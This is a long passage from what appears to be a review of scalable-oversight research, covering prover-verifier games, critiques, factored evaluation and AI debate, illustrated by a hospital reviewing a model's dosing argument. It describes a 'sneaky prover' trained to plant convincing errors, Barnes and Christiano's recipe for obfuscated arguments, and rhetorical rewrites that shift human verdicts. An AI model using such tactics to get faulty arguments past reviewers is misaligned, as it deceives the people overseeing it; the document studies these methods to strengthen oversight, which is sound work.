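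4. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful prover's right ones. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start again from the original models.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for that problem. For a solution that scores 2 points above average, the rewards are:

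| Prover's role and the verifier's score | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful, 2 above average | +2 | −2 |
| Sneaky, 2 above average | −2 | +2 |
| Either role, below average | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover scores −1 for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier, the same as for an unconvincing wrong one, so it has to show its working in a form that a weaker model can accept. It scores even lower for very convincing mistakes. Wen and colleagues rewarded only approval, which gives a model no such reason to avoid convincing mistakes.

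To see whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The first prover was trained only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem several times, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems the prover often got wrong, where review matters most.

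Over successive rounds of the two-role training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. So the training mainly preserved legibility that the model would otherwise have lost. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, which the researchers call a legibility tax. The −1 for correct but unconvincing solutions may be part of the reason, since it discourages methods that work but that the small verifier can't follow.

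The experiment used only one time limit, so it can't show whether clearer solutions helped contractors catch errors they would have missed even with unlimited time, or only helped them catch errors sooner. The problems were also easy enough for most adults to solve in a few minutes with a pencil. And the method needs an answer key, which exists for school maths but not for most new dosing schedules.

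Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, but it suggests that a hospital could use a model like this to plant realistic errors. The danger is that someone else could use it to get bad arguments past reviewers.

The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions became hard for people to check. A verifier that stands in for a human reader apparently has to be weaker than the model it checks, but still capable enough to check it.

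*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a separate translator to turn its solutions into a form that a verifier can check. This improved legibility without reducing accuracy, although nobody has yet measured the improvement with human readers. The paper also suggests that the original tax may have arisen partly because the prover had to write its proof without thinking first. Current reasoning models do think first, so the tax may be smaller for them.

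Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, trained two small models to mark each point in a trace where their working answer changed. This is close to what the readers in *When the Chain Breaks* wanted. In the dosing trace, a mark would show where the model switched from recommending a lower dose to recommending the usual one, and the administrator could start reading there. The marks didn't reduce accuracy. On a set of competition maths problems, one model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 69.2% and the other's from 54.4% to 56.7%. In a simulated world with hazards, a simple program that read the marked answers and blocked unsafe moves raised the success rate from 46% to 96%. Cui and colleagues tested the marks only with automatic monitors, so it is still a guess that they would help human readers, though an easy one to test.

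### Explanations and critiques

The hospital could add a second text that explains or criticises the argument, instead of changing how the model writes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites Fok and Weld's 2024 argument that AI assistance improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. The maze experiments fit this argument well, since directions that took effort to follow did no better than giving no explanation.

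By this standard, an explanation can be true and well written but still useless, because it leaves the reader with as much work as before. "The trial's patients had healthy kidneys, as its first table shows" is useful to the administrator because it takes a minute to check, whereas checking "the trial supports the proposed dose" means reading the trial.

Critiques have an advantage here, because a good one tells the reviewer where to look. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by a model help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. But a critique can overlook the real error, and a reviewer who trusts it may then search the rest of the argument less carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers catch 40% of errors on their own, 80% when a critique names the error, and 30% when a critique misses it. If the critiques name a share *f* of the errors, reviewers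 catch

0.8*f* + 0.3(1 − *f*)

of them. This beats working alone once *f* exceeds 0.2. At *f* = 0.6, reviewers catch 60%. The hospital can estimate all three rates with planted errors. It should include sound arguments with mistaken critiques too, since a critic that always finds fault will lead reviewers to reject good work.

A critique saves less effort when the reviewer doesn't know the subject. The pharmacologist will see the problem at once when told that the trial enrolled the wrong patients. The administrator also needs someone to explain why the patients' kidneys matter, and can't easily tell a sound objection from a silly one.

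Explanations can also do harm. Si and colleagues (2024), cited in the same paper, found that a language model's explanations made people more efficient at fact-checking but led them to accept wrong answers that were convincing.

### Does easier reading make people careless?

Si and colleagues' result suggests that text that feels easy to read may make reviewers less vigilant without improving their understanding. Kirchner and colleagues' study provides some evidence against this, because its contractors became both faster and more accurate as the solutions became clearer. The results may differ because a worked solution shows each step where an error could be, whereas an explanation often only gives reasons to accept the answer.

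Summaries call for particular caution. Bhambri and colleagues found that people preferred them to raw traces by a wide margin, but Li and colleagues warn that summarising a trace can remove hedging, backtracking and self-corrections, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. If the trace contained hesitation over whether the trial applied to patients with weak kidneys, that may be the administrator's best clue, and a summary of under 100 words might well omit it.

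The hospital can find out what a clearer text does to its own reviewers. It needs an original and a rewritten version of each argument, with the same claims and, in half the arguments, the same planted error. Each reviewer should see only one version. Counting caught errors isn't enough, because a text that makes people readier to approve everything will also raise the number of sound arguments they approve. Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called *d*′:

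*d*′ = z(share of sound arguments approved) − z(share of faulty arguments approved),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means that reviewers are better at telling sound arguments from faulty ones. In this invented example, the rewrite has either of two effects:

| Version | Sound arguments approved | Faulty arguments approved | *d*′ |
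| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80% | 60% | 0.59 |
| Rewritten, reviewers less vigilant | 90% | 75% | 0.61 |
| Rewritten, reviewers understand more | 90% | 40% | 1.53 |

In both cases reviewers approve more of the sound arguments and would probably say the new version was easier to read, so only the share of faulty arguments they approve shows whether the rewrite helped. Detecting the fall from 60% to 40% takes roughly 100 planted errors in each version, and the rise from 60% to 75% takes about 150.

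Reviewers should decide when to stop reading, because one way an easier text could do harm is by leading them to stop too early. If they approve more faulty arguments with the clearer text, the hospital can repeat the test with a minimum reading time. If the harm disappears, reviewers had been stopping too early, and the hospital can keep both the clearer text and the minimum. If it persists, the rewriting has probably hidden something reviewers had been using, such as a hedge or an awkward detail about the patients, and the hospital should put it back.

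## Divide the review into small checks

Even with a clearer text, the administrator still has to follow nine pages. The hospital could instead ask the administrator to judge one step, chosen so that the argument fails if that step does. The administrator would then have less to read and remember. Theorists have worked out that a reviewer would need to read surprisingly little, provided the reviewer judges it correctly.

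### One step out of a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method called cross-examination. One model, the solver, writes out every step of a computation. Another, the challenger, either accepts the work or points to one step it says is wrong. The reviewer checks only that step. If the solver's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps from correct inputs lead to a correct answer. A good enough challenger can therefore always find a faulty step. If every step is right, the challenger has no faulty step to point to, so the reviewer sides with the solver.

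Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits a reviewer must read to be sure of the right verdict. They treat the computation as a network of simple gates, each of which turns two bits into one. If the network has *s* gates, the reviewer reads:

1. the challenger's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits because it has to single out one gate among *s*;
2. the value the solver wrote for that gate, which is one bit;
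3. the values of the gate's two inputs, which are two bits.

The reviewer already knows what type of gate it is, so these three values show whether the output follows from the inputs. The total is log₂ *s* + 3 bits. A computation of 2²⁰ steps, a little over a million, needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling its length adds one bit, and a computation of about a trillion steps needs only 43.

No other protocol can do much better. Each bit the reviewer reads at most doubles the number of places they might look next, so reading 20 bits lets them reach only about a million places. If the answer depends on each of a million input bits, the reviewer has to read about 20 bits. Choosing at random which bits to read saves at most three.

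Code review is a more concrete example of the same narrowing. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one model defending a large code change against another model's criticism. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function, and the critic disputes one call to a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

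The bound of 23 bits counts only what the reviewer reads. Twenty of those bits are an address, like "page six, line 14", and the theory assumes that the reviewer always judges the other three correctly. So the bound shows that a reviewer can have very little to read, but it doesn't address how hard that material is to understand. If the administrator misjudges the disputed step 30% of the time, the verdict is wrong 30% of the time, however many steps the computation had. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, lists sufficiently reliable human input among its assumptions.

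### Allowing for mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* replaces the flawless reviewer with one who carries out each check correctly with probability *c*, the check reliability. The reviewer chooses a check, asks the model for the necessary details, and carries it out. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails and, in the simplest version, accepts it after *n* checks pass.

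The model needs two more numbers. The first, *q*, is the highest probability that a correctly performed check misses what is wrong with a false claim, for instance because the check is in the wrong place. The second, *a*, is the probability that the AI gives an adequate answer when the claim is true.

A false claim fails whenever the check would expose it and the reviewer does the check properly, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). The chance that it passes all *n* checks is therefore at most

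R = [1 − c₁(1 − q)] × [1 − c₂(1 − q)] × … × [1 − cₙ(1 − q)].

A true claim passes whenever the AI answers adequately and the reviewer makes no mistake, so its chance of passing all *n* checks is at least

C = a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × aₙcₙ.

Every added check lowers both numbers, making a wrong approval less likely but giving a sound argument another chance to be rejected by mistake. These are guarantees for the worst case, in which a botched check always gives the wrong verdict. In practice, a botched check will sometimes give the right one.

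In the paper's main example, the reviewer should accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. The AI always answers adequately, *q* is 0.2, and reliability starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 with each check as the reviewer tires. One check could let through 21% of false claims, but two checks lower that to 4.5%. After eleven checks, a true claim still has an 80.1% chance of passing, but a twelfth would lower it to 78%. The formulas therefore guarantee both targets for reviews of 2 to 11 checks.

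Those are very reliable reviewers. The table keeps the same targets and the same *q* but holds reliability constant at lower levels.

| Check reliability *c* | Fewest checks that keep false approvals to 10% | Chance that a true claim passes that many | Certified lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 2 | 96% | 2 to 11 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 90% | 2 to 4 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 81% | 2 only |
| 0.80 | 3 | 51% | none |
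| 0.70 | 3 | 34% | none |

No review length is certified when *c* is below about 0.894. Meeting the false-approval target takes at least two checks, and a true claim passes two checks 80% of the time only if *c*² is at least 0.8. A reviewer with a *c* of 0.7 can still keep out false claims with three checks, but a true claim is then guaranteed only a 34% chance of passing. A hospital that counted only wrong approvals would think this review was working well, even though its reviewers might be rejecting two out of three sound arguments.

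More time helps only if it raises *c*. The paper suggests this formula for a single check:

c = f(effort, expertise) × exp(−load / r(expertise)).

Here f rises with effort and expertise but never exceeds 1, and r rises with expertise, so the same cognitive load reduces an expert's reliability less. Regardless of effort, reliability *c* can't exceed exp(−load/r). This ceiling is like the one in the curve of detection against time, and smaller checks raise it by lowering the load. In the paper's illustrative numbers, r is 1 for someone with no expertise and about 3.4 for its example reviewer. To reach a reliability of 0.894 with f at its maximum, the load must stay below 0.11 for the novice and 0.38 for the example reviewer. Nobody has measured these quantities in people, so the formula shows how they might interact but not how large they are.

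### When splitting a check pays

Small checks divide the reviewer's effort, but every one of them has to go right, so they are worthwhile only if their total load is sufficiently lower than that of one big check. The paper gives an example in which a model outputs a table of numbers as the product of two others, each 20 by 20. The reviewer can multiply the two tables in full, or multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and see whether the results agree. If the product is wrong anywhere, this second test detects it at least half the time.

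The targets are to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones. Under the paper's assumptions, a reviewer who multiplies everything out is correct 93.8% of the time and so may accept 6.2% of wrong products, which misses the first target. Five random tests with the same total effort meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3% of wrong products and at least 91.1% of right ones. Four tests accept too many wrong products, and six reject too many right ones. The advantage is fragile because a full multiplication only half as demanding as the paper assumes would meet both targets with a single check.

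Random checks are much less useful when an error could be in any one of many places. In another example from the paper, a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as not giving a speaker two sessions at once. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of testing it. With a reliability of 0.9 per check, the reviewer would need 332 passed checks to keep false approvals to 5%. If only one check in five is random and the rest follow up on the model's answers, the number rises to 1,663.

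If the reviewer checks each of the 100 requirements once and is right 90% of the time on each, and a single mistake is enough to reject a schedule, then a sound schedule is guaranteed only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing. To pass 80% of sound schedules, the reviewer would have to be right 99.8% of the time on each check.

A nine-page argument with one bad step is more like the schedule example than the multiplication example. The value of *q* = 0.2 in the main example requires something to lead the reviewer to the bad step four times out of five. In cross-examination, that is the challenger's job. A challenger that overlooks an error once will probably overlook it again when asked for another step, so later checks may catch much less than the formula implies.

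### Buying reliability

An organisation can buy more reliable checks by having several people do each one. If three reviewers each have a reliability of 0.8 and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

That is just above the 0.894 needed, so two checks, each decided by majority, would meet both targets. If each reviewer has a 0.7 chance of being right, each check needs nine reviewers. Adding reviewers doesn't help when that chance is 0.5, because everyone is guessing.

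Asking for a second opinion only when a check fails works about as well. Suppose the hospital rejects an argument only if a second reviewer also fails it on the same check. With reviewers at 0.8, a sound step passes at least 96% of the time. Four checks let through at most 5.7% of false claims and pass at least 85% of true ones. A true claim needs about five judgments in all, about as many as majority voting needs when the third reviewer votes only to break ties.

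Both schemes turn an internal cost into an external one, but they depend on reviewers making independent mistakes. Suppose 15% of checks contain a trap that fools everybody, and the reviewers' remaining mistakes are independent. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of three is right only 84% of the time, and adding more reviewers can't raise that above 85%. On page six, three administrators who don't know that the kidneys clear this drug are no better than one. Hiring one pharmacologist would be a better use of the money.

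### Film reviews, one step at a time

The main experiment on whether people can judge isolated steps well enough had discouraging results. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested factored evaluation, in which each reviewer sees only one step of an argument. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Some participants then judged whether a subclaim followed from its quotations, and others judged whether the main claim followed from its subclaims.

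The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments, with at least four people rating each step. An argument passed only if all its steps did. Under the most favourable settings for combining the ratings, this method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so the steps did provide information about whether the claim was true.

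The method kept out false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones, as expected from multiplying the pass rates of the steps. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so true claims passed about as often as they would if each step had an 81% chance of passing.

Even that result overstates how well the method works, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Another reasonable choice of settings lowered accuracy from 69% to 55%. Arguments broken into multiple steps did only slightly better than single-step arguments, and the difference could be due to chance.

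Reviewers disagreed widely about the same step, but they also leaned in the same direction. For most steps the average rating was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim. A majority vote would have been useful if disagreement were the only problem, but averaging more ratings with the same bias would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

Ought also examined nine false claims that passed under one of the settings. In eight, reviewers had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a critic was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the critic was excited to see it spread, but not that the critic cared about the political message. The critic was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Rebuttals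 had to be quotations, which could not show that evidence was missing.

Another false claim described a film's activists as high-school students. Quotations calling them "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The rest of the review showed that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered, and a rebuttal could have only 200 characters.

Splitting an argument can hide an error in the same way. If the administrator sees only page six and the cited table, the figure for drug clearance matches its source, and the check passes. The error is a mismatch between the patients in the cited trial and the patients described on page one. In a network of gates, each gate appears with everything it depends on, so every error is visible at some gate. A written argument has that property only if someone lists, under each step, all the facts it relies on. If the list omits the patients'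 kidney function, making the check smaller lowers the load but raises *q*.

The experiment was exploratory. The experts who wrote the claims worked for Ought and knew what the study was for, and the instructions changed slightly during the experiment. Better rebuttals or clearer steps might have helped a lot, but Ought had not yet tried its proposed fixes.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

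Cross-examination also depends on the challenger being able to find the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics problems in which the challenger couldn't. People played both the debaters and the judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

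They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks a number X of suitable size and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of the claims is false, and a primality test can show that the number has factors. But to reliably say which claim to attack, an honest opponent would have to be able to factor the number, which is far harder. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone, since a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

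In their recipe for such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The dishonest debater argues for it, then repeats the procedure one level down. After enough rounds, the argument rests on many plausible assumptions, some of them false, and the opponent can say only that each one might be false.

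An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one. It may also have many steps that all have to hold, and a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A reviewer who samples steps finds that every one is right in the honest argument and almost every one is right in the obfuscated argument. In the honest physics arguments, disputes often came down to whether a single statement was certain or just very likely, and a reviewer often had to be at least 99% confident about it to reach the right verdict. Barnes and Christiano think that is probably too much to ask, and very few reviewers in the earlier table would manage it.

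This problem differs from the administrator's on page six. Even a pharmacologist can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because each step looks fine to an expert. Neither extra time nor clearer writing helps much when there are thousands of steps. Debate was efficient because the challenger could find the error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their bound of log₂ *s* + 3 holds when the debaters' computing power is limited.

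One approach is to make the solver write out its complete argument, in full detail and in a form people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) gives protocols of this kind in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. For a large code change, the solver would have to write documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. The reviewer would still read very little of it, but writing it all may take too much work.

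### Making the author find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, a protocol that shifts the burden of finding the error. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims. An estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to attack any of them. The prover must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

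Suppose an argument has 20 subclaims, all of which must hold, and one is false but nobody knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 95% probability of being true. The prover can't gain by disputing any one estimate, since a subclaim picked at random is true 95% of the time. Yet if the subclaims were independent, all 20 would hold only 36% of the time, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because the prover doesn't know where the error is either.

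The protocol guarantees two things. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover wins against any dishonest estimator, on the condition that the prover can find a stable way to break down the claim. Stable means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion. (The original proof contained an error in how it defined stability, which a version from July 2026 corrects.)

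If an honest prover's argument depends on 20 true subclaims, all of them necessary, the argument isn't stable. A dishonest estimator can give each subclaim a 95% probability. Each estimate is only slightly too low, which is hard to demonstrate, but together they make the conclusion look unlikely, and the protocol rejects a correct argument. If the conclusion needed only any 12 of the 20 subclaims, the same doubts would hardly matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept such rejections as erring on the side of safety, and say that stability is needed only for the protocol to be useful. But rejecting good arguments is also a problem for a hospital that needs an answer.

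*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The solver states which subclaims are true. The challenger may object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these subclaims, and the solver loses if the objection is right. If the challenger doesn't object, it picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so it no longer has to know which subclaim is false.

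Suppose a conclusion holds if most published papers support it, and the solver claims that two thirds do. If the conclusion is false, the solver must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive. That is at least a quarter of the papers it claims are supportive, so checking one of those at random exposes the solver with probability at least 1/4, and checking eleven does so about 96% of the time. But if the solver claims support from 50 papers out of 99, one misreported paper could reverse the result and the challenger would have to check all 50, so the protocol rules out such arguments.

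The chance of catching an error shrinks with each further level of subclaims. If the chance is 1/4 at each of three levels, one run catches a false claim with probability 1/64, and catching it 95% of the time takes about 190 runs, each ending in one human judgment. An argument that splits every claim into 99 subclaims at each of those levels has far more statements at the bottom, 970,299. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that only asks people questions and takes their answers as given can do substantially better.

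However, it takes those answers as given. If the reviewer in the example of the papers has a reliability of 0.9, then keeping false approvals to 10% takes ten picks, and a true claim is guaranteed only a 35% chance of passing all ten. An implementation could ask for a second opinion on each failure, as before, but this helps only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

There is little evidence on whether real models would learn to debate this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the rules reward and what training can find, and say that model size doesn't fully explain it. But both roles used Llama 3.2 1B, which is tiny by current standards, so a larger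 model might do much better. The experiment also used other models in place of the human reviewer, so it didn't test how well people judge the final steps.

### Splitting up the dosing argument

The hospital could ask the model to rewrite its argument as numbered steps, each with its supporting facts and their sources. A second model would identify the step most likely to be wrong. The administrator might then read that the trial measured clearance in people with healthy kidneys, that the schedule is for people with weak kidneys, and that the kidneys remove the drug from the body. The administrator would then have to decide whether the trial's figure applies to the schedule. Many people with no training in pharmacology could answer that correctly, though they would not have found the problem in nine pages.

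The hospital can plant errors to find out which part of this arrangement fails. It can estimate *q* as the share of faulty arguments in which the second model names the faulty step. It can estimate *c* by giving reviewers steps it knows are sound or faulty and counting the correct verdicts separately for each kind. Measuring a reliability near 0.9 to within three percentage points takes about 400 such verdicts.

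Suppose the second model names the faulty step 70% of the time and reviewers then judge it correctly 90% of the time. One check would catch 63% of faulty arguments. Perfect reviewers would raise this only to 70%, while a perfect second model would raise it to 90%, so the hospital should look for a better second model before it trains its reviewers. If the two figures were swapped, it should help the reviewers judge more accurately, by adding missing facts to the steps or bringing in a pharmacologist.

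The hospital can also ask the model for separate lines of evidence, such as a second trial or a direct calculation of clearance, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on every step of one chain. Someone who knows the subject should still read the whole list of steps and look for omissions. Ought's reviewers missed omissions more often than any other error, and a reviewer who sees one step at a time has almost no chance of noticing them.

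## Have two models argue before a human judge

A second model that can point out the weakest step in the dosing argument can also debate it. One model defends the schedule, the other attacks it, and the administrator decides which is right. The opponent checks the cited trial, finds that its patients had healthy kidneys, and explains why that matters. This lowers the external cost because the administrator has less to search through. The internal cost should fall too, because comparing two accounts of one trial takes less knowledge than finding the problem alone.

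Debate works only if false claims are harder to defend than to refute, and if reviewers can recognise a refutation. It is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and one person decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that ordinary use of AI has the same structure. The experiments are harsher than ordinary use, though, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

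### Early debates with the text at hand

The first trials found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 194 online workers answer questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had two possible answers, and workers had 90 seconds with the story. Sometimes they also saw short quotations that a writer had picked to support each answer, and sometimes they saw both the quotations and a written argument for each side. On the largest group of questions, workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone and 73% with the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement, with workers right 72% of the time.

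In a pilot, time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same results. This is weak evidence about time, because reading the whole story would take about twenty minutes. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave 16 selected reviewers up to five minutes for each judgment and added a round of counter-arguments. Under the simpler of two pay schemes, reviewers answered correctly 72% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 75% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

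### Hiding the text from the reviewer

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, but they changed much more than the time. Their human debaters, mostly members of a university debating team, could read the whole story, while the reviewers never saw it. Each turn was limited to 750 characters (about 125 words), including up to 250 characters of quotations marked as verbatim. Reviewers could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a little of their score for each extra round. They were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

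Consultancies lasted longer than debates, at 4.0 rounds on average against 2.7, and revealed more of the story, at 5.8% against 3.5%. Reviewers still did worse with consultancies, so the extra reading did not make up for the lack of an opponent.

Most of the debaters in this study also had competitive debating experience, whereas freelance writers wrote the arguments in the earlier trials. So many things changed that the comparison can't show which one made debate work. The hidden text is a likely reason, because judges who can search the story themselves have less need for debaters to quote it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage has generally weakened when reviewers could see the passage. Some of the benefit may therefore come from finding evidence rather than from judging it better.

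Dishonest consultants fooled the reviewers 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so reviewers must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. Suppose a hospital's reviewers had the same error rates and received 1,000 arguments, 900 of them sound. With consultancy, they would approve 40 of the 100 faulty arguments and reject 108 sound ones. With debate, they would approve only 16 faulty arguments but reject 144 sound ones, because an opponent who always attacks will sometimes beat a correct argument. Real reviewers would probably reject fewer once they learned that most arguments were sound. But the example shows that debate is most useful when approving a faulty argument does much more harm than rejecting a sound one.

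Michael and colleagues also went through the roughly 25 mistakes in each format and recorded the causes. A mistake could have several.

| Cause of the mistake | Consultancies | Debates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | n/a |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Reviewer missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
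| Dishonest side played on the reviewer's mistaken intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Reviewer stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Exchange was hard to follow even for an attentive reviewer | 4% | 4% |

Missing a clear argument and stopping after one round look more like lapses of attention than limits of ability, although the scoring rule did encourage people to stop early. Overly confusing exchanges caused only about one mistake in each format. This is encouraging, but the stories required no specialist knowledge, so an administrator judging a dispute about pharmacology could do worse.

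Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and again hid the text. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), people were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% without one. Part of that 28-point gain must come from learning what was in the story, which a consultant could also have told them. Letting reviewers comment between rounds made little difference.

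Khan and colleagues found that model reviewers were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern with people. When GPT-4, a weak debater by current standards, did the arguing, reviewers were about as accurate in consultancy (80%) as in debate (78%), partly because GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers. Having an opponent may therefore matter more as models become more persuasive.

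### Two sides and no evidence to check

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total and no hidden text. The debates covered ten subjects in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, and the reviewers were not experts in them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate took two or three minutes to read. In consultancy, one copy took three turns and the reviewer could question it. The experimenters told everyone not to look anything up.

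Reviewers first chose between two general statements, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The experimenters kept roughly equal numbers of reviewers with right and wrong beliefs. Reviewers then chose between two more specific statements, read the debate about them and chose again.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
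| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

How often people switched answers is better evidence than the change in accuracy, because the debate group happened to start lower. After a debate, people who had been wrong were about three times as likely to switch as people who had been right. After a consultancy, about four in ten switched, whether they had been right or wrong, and their confidence rose more than in the debates. This would happen if people often went along with the consultant, who argued for each side equally often.

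Even so, 57.6% is a poor score when guessing between two statements would get 50%. With 92 people, the true figure could be from about 47% to 68%, so reviewers may have done no better than guessing. Those who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44%, still below 50%.

A lack of evidence could explain much of this. In one debate, the question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. One side said that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The other said that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly commercially at supersonic speed. A reviewer who has heard of Concorde can settle this immediately, but one who hasn't has to choose between two confident assertions. That reviewer could settle it with a minute in an encyclopedia, but not with another hour on the transcript.

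The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding an opponent, because debates also had six model turns while consultancies had only three. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. They were right 58% of the time, not significantly better than guessing, so it is unclear whether the benefit carried over.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had earlier tested debates about COVID-19 and climate change on people with mainstream or skeptical beliefs. Carro and colleagues report that participants in that study gained less from debate than participants in their own, but also started with higher accuracy. Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects partly because people tend to have weaker beliefs about them. Neither study tested the effect of beliefs about whether the model is usually right. A hospital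 administrator may have a strong opinion about that even if she has none about drug clearance.

### Rhetoric can move a verdict

An opponent can expose a bad argument, but both sides can use style to win. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 online participants read one debate without seeing the story and earned an extra 50 cents for siding with the right accuser.

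In 64 of the 68 debates, the experimenters had a model rewrite one side's arguments using one of four techniques: repeatedly returning to the side's opening point, using faulty logic, putting ordinary facts into technical language, or arguing at greater length. They applied each technique equally often to the true and the false accusation. On average, rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

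Lack of reading time is unlikely to explain this. Participants had to open the turns in order and spend a minimum time on each, and they could go back to earlier turns. Liu and colleagues also excluded 29 people who read faster than 400 words a minute, the top of the normal range. Most of the rewriting changed how a side presented its case without adding evidence, yet verdicts still shifted.

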